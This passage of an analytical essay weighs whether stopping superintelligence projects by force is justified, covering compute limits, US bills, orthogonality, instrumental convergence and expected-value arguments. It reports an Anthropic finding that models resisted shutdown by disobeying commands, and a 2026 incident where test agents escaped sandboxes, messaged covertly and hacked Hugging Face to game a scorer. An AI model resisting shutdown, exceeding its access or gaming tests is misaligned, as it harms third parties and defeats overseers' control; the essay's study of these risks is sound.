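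Scher and colleagues regard all their figures as guesses that need further study. They set the 10²⁴ limit at a level where they expect models to be safe given the algorithms of 2025, not where they estimate superintelligence begins. They are cautious mainly because a limit that is too high might allow a mistake that kills everyone, whereas one that is too low would deprive people of useful systems, which they concede is a real loss. The limit also allows for better algorithms, which would make a model trained at that level more capable by the time a treaty came into force. As a precedent for setting a limit below existing practice, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

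This reasoning is sensible if a developer who crosses the line only has to stop. It is harder to accept when combined with the presumption about aims, which treats every forbidden run as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity. With a wide margin of safety, most of those runs would have been harmless.

### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A fixed limit on operations gets weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C operations today, then after t years an equally capable one needs about

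C / 3ᵗ

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take a hundredth as much after a little over four years and fit under the 10²⁴ limit. The cap on chips would weaken at the same rate, so a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 0.6 after three years to give the same protection. If the trend went on for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

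The average includes sudden jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute. Governments would have time to adjust to a steady decline, but a jump might come without warning.

The draft deals with this in two ways. In an emergency, it lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the agreement of the United States and China. It also restricts research into better algorithms, which it presents as undesirable but unavoidable. The draft says this is practicable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Even so, enforcing a limit on computing operations would then also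 depend on governments knowing what a large number of researchers are working on. Barnett and Scher's research agenda of May 2025 still listed the viability of governing AI through compute as an open question.

A limit on training also misses improvements that involve no training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness and no extra training compute. The draft acknowledges that newer models also gain ability by doing more computation while they answer. According to the draft, the agreement should be sufficient if governments adopt it soon, but less so the longer they wait.

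### Definitions in American bills

Legislators in the United States have also tried to define superintelligence, with mixed results. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September of that year. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that somebody could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

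- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second condition is closer to most people's idea of AGI than of superintelligence, since a system can satisfy it by matching humans. The third makes the danger part of the definition, as MIRI's draft does, but in much more tentative language. Because the definition uses "potentially", "plausibly" and "easily", two honest officials could examine the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies.

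The bill bases developers' immediate duties on training compute rather than on its definition of superintelligence. Anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit it to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and could not deploy it without doing so. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The evaluators would be the main users of the definition, as a guide to what to look for. They would also have to draw up options for the government, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

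The U.S. Senate bill's trigger is a hundred times higher than MIRI's ceiling, and it leads to an examination rather than a prohibition. An examination has the advantage of measuring what the system can do instead of guessing from its size. But the bill requires a developer only to take part and hand over what the Department of Energy asks for, not to pass, so a company that complied could still build a dangerous system and use it. The threshold is also hard to update, because a change proposed by the Secretary of Energy takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution, and algorithms could improve faster than that. As of February 2026, the bill remained a proposal.

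Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter measure on 3 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the planned bill, defines a system as a superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

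The second of these resembles Article II, but a machine could meet it without being able to kill everybody. The first sets a very low bar. Hawley and Blumenthal use almost the same words, but their definition also requires a system to meet two other conditions, whereas here this one is enough by itself. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, a product already going on sale met the summary's definition of superintelligence, and the ban would apply to it at once.

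The accompanying press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the ban differently, as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments, and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The difference between matching and surpassing humans would matter a great deal to a defendant, because the proposed penalties are up to twenty years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a company. People need to be able to tell in advance whether they are about to break a criminal law, but an AI developer cannot know before training whether a model will match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

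A measure can avoid this difficulty by regulating something physical that anyone can see, such as the construction of a data centre. In a March 2026 draft bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres, and quoted the call for a prohibition on superintelligence among its reasons. But such a moratorium would block harmless uses of the new buildings as well as dangerous ones, and would not restrict training in existing data centres.

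### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

In the autumn of 2026 the US government adopted a very broad definition of superintelligence. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which covers exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. These are machine-based systems, including programs that recommend films, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

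Companies have used the word more selectively. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026) reports that Elon Musk plans to rename SpaceX's AI division SpaceXSI, while Sam Altman has no plans to rename OpenAI, though he said the company already talks about superintelligence at length. Meta had a division called Superintelligence Labs before Trump took up the term, but that name referred more to what the company hoped to build than to what it had. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the new usage "just marketing" in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, and Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, said it exaggerates what AI can do now.

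The order has little direct effect on a ban. It governs the executive branch's own documents and does not override laws, so a statute's own definition of artificial superintelligence would still apply. This could change, because the president's science adviser has sixty days from 29 September to propose a definition for Congress to enact, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

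The effect on public argument may be larger. Someone who has learned from a government website that superintelligence helps people find out about public services will reasonably think it absurd to demand that superintelligence be stopped. Someone else may conclude that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be harmless. Neither conclusion applies to a machine that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

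### False alarms

Those enforcing even a precise threshold will have incomplete information about the data centres it applies to. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The following numbers are invented, but they show what happens when a search is good and its target is rare. Suppose that an intelligence agency has a list of 200 suspect sites, exactly one of which is about to produce a superintelligence. Its method of detection has a 90 per cent chance of raising the alarm at the real site and a 5 per cent chance of raising it at each harmless one. On average it will produce

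- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alarms
- 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 false alarms

About 8 per cent of alarms are therefore true, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95). A government that bombed every site with an alarm would expect to destroy about ten harmless sites, and would still have a one in ten chance of missing the dangerous one.

Repeating the test at every site that raised an alarm helps considerably. If the errors are independent, about 62 per cent of the sites that fail twice will be dangerous on average. But the chance of catching the dangerous site falls to 81 per cent, and the errors may well not be independent. A harmless company that looks suspicious because it uses a lot of electricity may also turn inspectors away to protect its trade secrets. The result also depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are. With 20 dangerous sites on the list instead of one, two-thirds of the alarms would be true after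 a single test.

Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they bring smaller clusters under suspicion. There are more of these, and they are harder to find.

MIRI's presumption reduces the number of false alarms by having inspectors look for undeclared chips and oversized training runs, which are easier to confirm than an approaching superintelligence and probably more common. Suppose that 30 of the 200 sites are breaking the limits, including the one that is truly dangerous. The same error rates would produce about 27 true alarms and 8.5 false ones, so an official could be fairly confident that a flagged site had broken the rules. He would have much less reason to believe that it was about to produce a superintelligence, since at most one of those 27 sites would be.

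## Why a superintelligence is expected to be lethal

Even if inspectors correctly identify a project that is about to produce a superintelligence, the project is an emergency only if the system would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity.

The usual argument that a superintelligence would be lethal begins with the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Whatever its goals are, it will probably have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If it is far more capable than people, it could gain an advantage that they can never reverse. Its developers would therefore have to get it right the first time, because nobody could try again after a failure.

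### Intelligence does not settle goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples are machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligent sand-counting machine would be very good at counting sand, but its intelligence would not give it a reason to pursue anything else for its own sake.

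This seems odd partly because the clever people we know all care about more than sand. Bostrom answers that human minds are very similar to one another compared with the range of minds that could exist. A machine has no evolutionary history, so it need not care even about food, injury or offspring, as one might expect an alien would.

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. Bostrom replies that he means something narrower by intelligence, roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan the rest of his week brilliantly. Similarly, a machine might be unable to appreciate morality and still be an excellent strategist.

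In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower form of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are possible, both as theoretical ideals like AIXI and as physical machines.

Both philosophers are making claims about what is possible. Bostrom accepts that somebody could build a superintelligence that values human welfare, although he thinks one whose only goal is calculating the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build. Orthogonality therefore removes a reason to feel safe, but it doesn't show that any particular machine would be dangerous.

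### Why different goals lead to similar plans

The danger comes from what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi will calculate more digits if it has more computers, and fewer if somebody switches it off or reprograms it to write poetry. It therefore has reasons to acquire computers, to survive and to stop people from changing its goal. People also use energy and materials that the machine could use, and they might interfere with it, so it may have a reason to remove them.

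Even a modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to recount them again and again, and it would have no reason to stop if recounting did not set back any of its goals.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that superintelligent machines would have no desire for self-preservation unless somebody programmed it into them. Bostrom agrees that a machine might place no value on its own survival, but argues that it would still have a reason to survive if it had a goal for the future and could help achieve it. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His example is that most people have a good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

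LeCun's objection is more convincing for systems that do not plan far ahead. A program that answers one question and stops has little to gain from surviving. Some evidence about systems that do plan comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2025 that models would, in some circumstances, break laws and disobey direct commands to prevent their shutdown or replacement, even if people would die as a result. Nobody had deliberately programmed the models to do this. They might have reasoned their way to it, as Bostrom's account predicts, or they might have imitated the many stories in which machines fight to survive. Either explanation is a problem for LeCun, but only the first supports the claim that almost any goal would produce the same behaviour.

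Bostrom adds some qualifications that popular versions of the argument often leave out. An agent with weak technology may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort. An agent that faces rivals of similar power has strategic reasons to hold back, which he says we do not fully understand. It might also change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

### An advantage that nobody can reverse

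A machine with reasons to seize everything is harmless if it is too weak to do so. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument in his 2014 book, therefore lists a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of every resource on Earth, including people. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom calls an agent in this position a singleton, meaning that it has no serious rivals and can decide policy for the whole world on its own.

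People usually survive their mistakes with a new technology because they can correct them. When a bridge falls down, engineers find out why and build the next one differently. A singleton would have both a reason and the power to prevent any correction, so humanity might lose control permanently even if nobody died.

Bostrom warns that a machine might cooperate while cooperation served its goal, then turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Good behaviour in tests on a weak system may therefore reveal little about what it would do once it was strong. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers get only one real attempt. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the first system strong enough to take over is also the first true test of their methods.

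Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be any such moment. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan gave part of the reason in a 2026 conversation with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He expects gains in capability to take decades to affect the world, for good or bad, because there are so many bottlenecks in between. If he is right, people will see many small failures before any large one and have time to learn from them.

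But most of these bottlenecks concern adoption. A hospital is slow to use a new system because it has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and check that the system works. A system pursuing its own ends would not have to wait for customers. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. People who fear a singleton generally expect such a discontinuity, so the two camps disagree mainly about whether it will happen.

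Physical bottlenecks are harder to dismiss because a machine needs power stations and chip factories, which people currently run. A superintelligence that killed everyone too early would lose its electricity. It therefore has a reason to wait or to build replacements first, which gives people some leverage in the meantime. Whether they could stop a system that was already running is a separate question.

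### A conditional danger and a near-certain one

Writers who accept all of this reasoning still differ about how confident to be in the conclusion. In his book, Bostrom calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. He is more guarded in his 2012 paper, where he says that a machine would turn on humanity if it expected this to serve its goal better, and that nobody should simply assume otherwise. He allows that designers might succeed in giving a machine the goal they intended.

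Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to certain that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built a superintelligence with present methods and understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't choose what goals a model ends up with, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans came to enjoy sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories. They think very few of the goals a machine might acquire would be best achieved in a world full of free, living people.

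One can accept the last point and still doubt the conclusion. Training starts from an enormous amount of human writing and favours behaviour that people approve of, which might make tolerable goals much more likely than their share of all possible goals suggests. Those who expect a lethal outcome reply that a machine can behave well in training and still have a goal that diverges from what people want later, when it has options it never had before. Neither side can settle this by inspecting a model, because nobody can yet reliably work out its goals from the numbers inside it.

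The argument for stopping a superintelligence includes the claim that it would *probably* be lethal. Bostrom's reasoning alone shows only that this outcome is plausible, and a plausible outcome may be quite unlikely. Showing that it is probable also requires the premise about training, or another premise that supports the same conclusion.

### Whether a selfish superintelligence would trade

Even a machine that is misaligned and stronger than everyone might do better by keeping people alive. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes this case with a series of simple games. In these games, the superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can either buy or steal from the humans who own it.

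If governments can punish theft, and they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the machine buys what it wants instead of stealing it. Thompson's next game puts humanity in a weaker position. No government can punish the machine, but people can move some of their production to territory that a rival superintelligence controls. Taking everything would drive them away, so a patient machine takes only part.

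In the third game there is nowhere to go. The machine can take everything now, which destroys people's reason to produce much later, or it can tax them indefinitely. Let S be what it gains from taking everything once, T what it gains from taxation in each period, and s what it can still take in each later period after the initial plunder. Let δ be the value that it places on a gain in the next period as a fraction of the same gain now. It prefers taxation when

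δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented values of 100 for S, 40 for T and 10 for s, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the machine taxes if it values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers favour short-sighted AI because it may be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown, but it could therefore be more destructive if it became powerful anyway.

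In the final game, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing only enough to live on, because the machine cannot steal zinc that nobody has made. If the machine is patient enough, it pays them in advance to make more; otherwise it ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the machine, they cannot escape it, and it is short-sighted.

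The result depends heavily on the assumption that T is larger than s, meaning that the machine gets more from taxing people than it could get after ruining them. If it could instead replace the workers with robots and obtain 60 in every later period, the condition would become 40δ ≥ 60, which no δ up to 1 satisfies. Even a perfectly patient machine would then take everything.

Thompson argues that human labour would remain worth having even if the machine were better at everything, because the machine could leave the mining to people and spend its own time on something more valuable, such as designing nanomachines. This is the principle of comparative advantage. It shows that two parties who both exist can usually gain from exchange, but not that the machine would keep people alive when it could use their land and energy for something else. Horses could still pull carts after the motor car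 arrived, but their owners kept far fewer of them.

Thompson also considers a machine that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, as a polluter does. People might pay it to stop, if bargaining were easy enough. But it is hard to see what they could offer it if they had nothing it wanted.

People could survive in Thompson's model without being safe. His machine buys zinc only in the first and last games and takes it by force in the others. He compares it to a "rational autocrat" and says that if it enslaved people, it would have reason to feed them, educate them and give them medical care for the sake of their output. If humanity lived like this forever, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe as the term is usually defined. The model is a good objection to the claim that everyone would die, but a weaker one to the claim that people would lose control of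 their future.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of how real systems behave, and both sides of the argument have cited it. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that AI agents escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them, exchanged messages without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

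METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The motive the agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

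This looks much like instrumental convergence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and access to other people's computers seemed useful for that. Nobody had given them the goal of breaking into another company. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the group. One of them noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then went back to looking for a solution, so recognising a rule was evidently not enough to make an agent follow it.

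However, people contained the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later. OpenAI then quarantined the main model responsible and delayed its largest training runs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) mentions that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. The agents also got in one another's way, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus found it a small comfort that the system was cheating on a test rather than trying to control the world, but he still thought the incident should be a wake-up call.

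The containment offers only limited reassurance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them. One OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorised messages in late May, about seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. The independent investigators did not examine how well the safeguards worked, so the evidence for successful containment comes mostly from the two companies. These agents were also not superintelligent, so stopping them is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could be stopped.

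In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, treats the episode as evidence that the developer's testing and containment were inadequate, and objects to describing it as a machine being reckless. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times, in *‘Primarily a PR story’*, that OpenAI advertises the danger of its products to make them look powerful. Both may be right about the company, but Bostrom's argument requires only that a system, with or without a will of its own, finds effective means to its goal and is not held back by rules its makers thought it would follow.

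The incident is probably most relevant to the claim that there is no second try. OpenAI did get one, and it has tightened its safeguards as a result. Developers can learn a great deal from the failures of weak systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the lessons may not carry over to a system that is much better at hiding what it is doing.

### How likely researchers think it is

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. One question asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g.,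 human extinction)". Thirty-eight per cent put at least 10 per cent on the extremely bad outcome, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

The wording of the question noticeably affected the answers. Other questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and on one of these the share who gave a probability of at least 10 per cent rose to 51 per cent. The median was 5 per cent when respondents were asked whether advances in AI would cause such an outcome, and 10 per cent when a different group was asked whether human inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

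A smaller survey from 2025 suggests that many experts have not considered the main argument. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence.

People chosen for their forecasting record have given much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among specialists in AI risk. Some people are far more worried. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, though he called the risk from existing models low.

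These numbers answer different questions. If superintelligence is the only way that AI could cause extinction, the overall probability is

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(extinction, if it is built)

Someone who says 10 per cent may think that superintelligence is certain to arrive and will probably be harmless, or that it has only a one in five chance of arriving before the deadline and an even chance of killing everyone if it does. An official deciding whether to stop a particular project needs to know how likely a superintelligence would be to kill everyone if that project built one, and none of the surveys asked for that probability.

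Narayanan and Kapoor would not use such figures for policy. *At a glance*, a guide to their writing, lists a 2024 essay whose title calls existential-risk probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy". An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there are no records of earlier superintelligences to count. Researchers who build AI have no proven skill at forecasting its effects on civilisation. Of those contacted, 85 per cent did not reply, so the ones who did may be unusually worried or interested.

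The surveys are still good evidence that concern about extinction is common among people who know the technology, so it is hard to dismiss as a fringe belief. They do not show that the true probability is 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, so any expected death toll calculated from these numbers is just as uncertain.

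## The argument from expected value

People often guard against dangers they think unlikely. A family insures a house that will probably never burn down, because a fire would cost far more than the premium. The argument from expected value applies this reasoning to superintelligence. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of everyone dying can outweigh a large chance of a few people dying. If the argument works, we don't need to know whether the probability of extinction is 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent, as long as drastic action would prevent more expected harm than it causes.

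### Bostrom's rule of thumb and his case for a strike

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, set out most of the elements of this argument. He wrote that people have to act on their best estimate of a probability, even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but people did not know that at the time, so the test was an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. He also wrote that even the worst catastrophes in history, including both world wars, were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, because they did not decide the long-term fate of the species.

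Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Since no act can rule out extinction, under maximin everyone should assume that extinction is coming and enjoy the time left. Maxipok instead favours whatever makes extinction less probable. Someone who treated it as an absolute law would be close to the strong claim, because any act that lowered the total risk would be justified, however many people it killed. But Bostrom called it a rule of thumb "at best", and said that there are clearly other moral objectives.

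The same paper defends pre-emptive force in a case about nanotechnology. Suppose a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for self-replicating robots able to destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, and defences against them are years away. Most countries agree to regulate the machines, but a few refuse. Bostrom argues that the others should first try persuasion and pressure, then use force if everything else fails. He would treat a decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

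Bostrom's example is a version of the limited claim. A powerful state or a coalition uses force after persuasion has failed, and it must use no more than necessary. Bostrom suggests compensating the people of the country attacked, since many of them would not be responsible for their leaders' decision. He also stipulates that failure to act would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability", so his example does not depend on multiplying a tiny chance by a huge loss.

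A few paragraphs later, Bostrom argues that getting superintelligence early is desirable. He says that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with all the other dangers, including nanotechnology. Anyone who uses the passage on pre-emption to justify bombing an AI project is therefore applying Bostrom's reasoning to a technology he wanted to hasten. That is legitimate if the facts are similar enough, but he did not recommend it.

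Bostrom generalised the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states acquire much stronger powers of preventive policing and global governance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

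He considers severe remedies, including continuous surveillance of everybody. He also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He predicts that, if homemade bombs had ruined a few great cities, there would be strong support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

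But Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the case for these powers strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he offers no judgement on whether their benefits outweigh dangers such as despotism. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people misread Bostrom as calling mass surveillance necessary in general, when he had claimed this only for a world with a technology that, for example, makes it easy to create a pandemic. In a note, Bostrom mentions the race to build superintelligence as a situation in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead.

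### The test and a worked example

Neither paper gives a formula for deciding when to strike, but the reasoning suggests one. A government should act only if

Δp × N > H

where Δp is the amount by which the act reduces the probability of extinction, N is the number of lives at stake, and H is the number of deaths the act itself can be expected to cause. The test is a minimum requirement. An act that passes it could still violate somebody's rights, which is a separate question.

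Suppose a coalition is considering an air raid on a data centre, with these assumptions, all of them invented except the size of the population:

- **Lives at stake:** the 8.2 billion people now alive.
- **Risk of war:** a 2 per cent chance that the raid starts a war that kills 2 billion people.
- **Other harm:** none, so the calculation ignores the people in the building.

The expected harm is 0.02 × 2 billion, or 40 million deaths. The raid breaks even when

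Δp = 40 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0049

or about 0.49 percentage points. If the probability of extinction is 10 per cent without the raid, the raid has to bring it below about 9.5 per cent.

People who favour force can reasonably say that this test looks easy to pass. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, the median answer in the largest survey of AI researchers, needs to believe only that the raid would remove a tenth of that risk. The fraction is much smaller for someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain.

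However, Δp is the change produced by one particular act, which may be small even when the danger is large. If five companies are about equally close to building a superintelligence, destroying one company's data centre may barely change the chance that somebody builds it. The break-even reduction also depends on the risk of war, and a 10 per cent chance of the same war would raise it to about 2.4 percentage points. A war that killed 2 billion people would itself count as the devastation of civilisation by Bostrom's definition, because it would exceed his threshold of 15 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 1.2 billion deaths.

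### When a strike makes the danger worse

The example assumes that the raid reduces the risk. The raid might instead persuade the government that owned the data centre to rebuild it underground, with fewer outside researchers to notice mistakes and more pressure to finish before the next attack.

Suppose again that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent without a raid. If the raid ends the project, the risk falls to 8 per cent, because other projects remain. If the raid drives the work into secrecy, the risk rises to 15 per cent. With a 40 per cent chance of secrecy, the risk after the raid is

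0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 15% = 10.8%

so Δp is minus 0.8 percentage points. The raid can be expected to cost about 66 million lives through the added risk of extinction, as well as the 40 million from the risk of war. On these numbers, it passes the test only if the chance of secrecy is below about 22 per cent.

The figures are made up, but the possibility is plausible. A later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), lists many ways even a peaceful pause could backfire. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous developers, states that had signed an agreement might run covert programmes, and accusations of cheating might lead to conflict. A bombing would give a government stronger reasons for secrecy than a treaty would.

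An advocate of force can answer that a hidden project would probably have fewer chips and make slower progress, and that the coalition could use the time to negotiate. If so, the risk in the secret case might be 9 per cent instead of 15, and the raid would reduce the danger whichever way the government responded. The dispute is then about how states behave after an attack. A larger estimate of the danger does not help to resolve it, and only makes the consequences of being wrong worse.

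### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Suppose that humanity could otherwise keep a steady population of a billion people for a billion years, with each person living for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person alive today. If each of them counts as much as a present life, the break-even reduction for the original raid becomes

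40 million / 10¹⁶ = 4 × 10⁻⁹

which is one chance in 250 million. Even if the raid were certain to start the war and kill 2 billion people, it would break even at one chance in 5 million. The present death toll has almost disappeared from the calculation, much as the world wars disappeared when Bostrom called them ripples.

Counting future people can also weigh against the raid, because it multiplies the harm of a failed raid by the same factor as the benefit of a successful one. In the secrecy case, where the risk of extinction rises by 0.8 percentage points, the expected loss becomes 80 trillion lives. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the raid raises or lowers the risk, however slightly, which is usually what the person deciding knows least about.

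Many people reject the step that produces these numbers. They think it is wrong to harm existing people, but that failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because it harms the people alive at the time, and the break-even reduction stays at about 0.49 points. The argument for drastic action can therefore be made without counting future generations, but it is then much easier to refute with ordinary facts about war.

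### Tiny probabilities

If a one-in-250-million chance of extinction counts as 40 million expected deaths, expected value can justify almost anything. Suppose a man claims that burning down a university's mathematics department would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 250 million, because one of its students might someday discover a dangerous algorithm. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to prove him wrong. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets his victim's wallet by promising an unimaginably large reward. However little the victim trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

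One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This avoids the mugger's conclusion, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. If each of a million experiments has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, ignoring them all would be a serious mistake.

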